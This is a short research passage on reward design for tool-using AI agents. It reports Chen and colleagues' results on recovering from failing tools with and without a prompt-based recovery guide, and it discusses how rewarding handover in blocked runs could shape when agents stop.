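The deduction for extra turns applies only to completed tasks, so a failing agent loses nothing by continuing unless it repeats the same call. Stopping early can't increase its partial credit. The reward therefore implies a threshold of 0, just like a simple reward for success. The push to stop comes from the prompt, which instructs the agent to hand over after it has tried the alternatives.

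Chen and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter agent on 402 new tasks. The "recovery guide" in the table is text in the prompt that lists alternative tools, past recovery rates and rules for when to retry or hand over.

| Agent | Success with working tools | Success with failing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Untrained, with recovery guide | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% |
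| Trained, with recovery guide | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training helped, but the guide alone helped more. These results cover only recovery, because the benchmark gives no credit for stopping on an impossible task. During training, the agent handed over 23.7% of runs before blocked tasks appeared and 33.3% afterward. The increase may only reflect the harder mix of tasks, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as evidence that the agent learned when to abstain.

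Handing over earned no reward in training because rewarding it might have encouraged agents to stop too soon. But the training program can check whether a run is blocked, so it could reward handing over only in blocked runs. If a correct handover earned 0.5, an agent that thought a block was 10% likely would expect only 0.05 from handing over. An agent that thought a block was 90% likely would expect 0.45, while continuing could earn a full reward at most 10% of the time.
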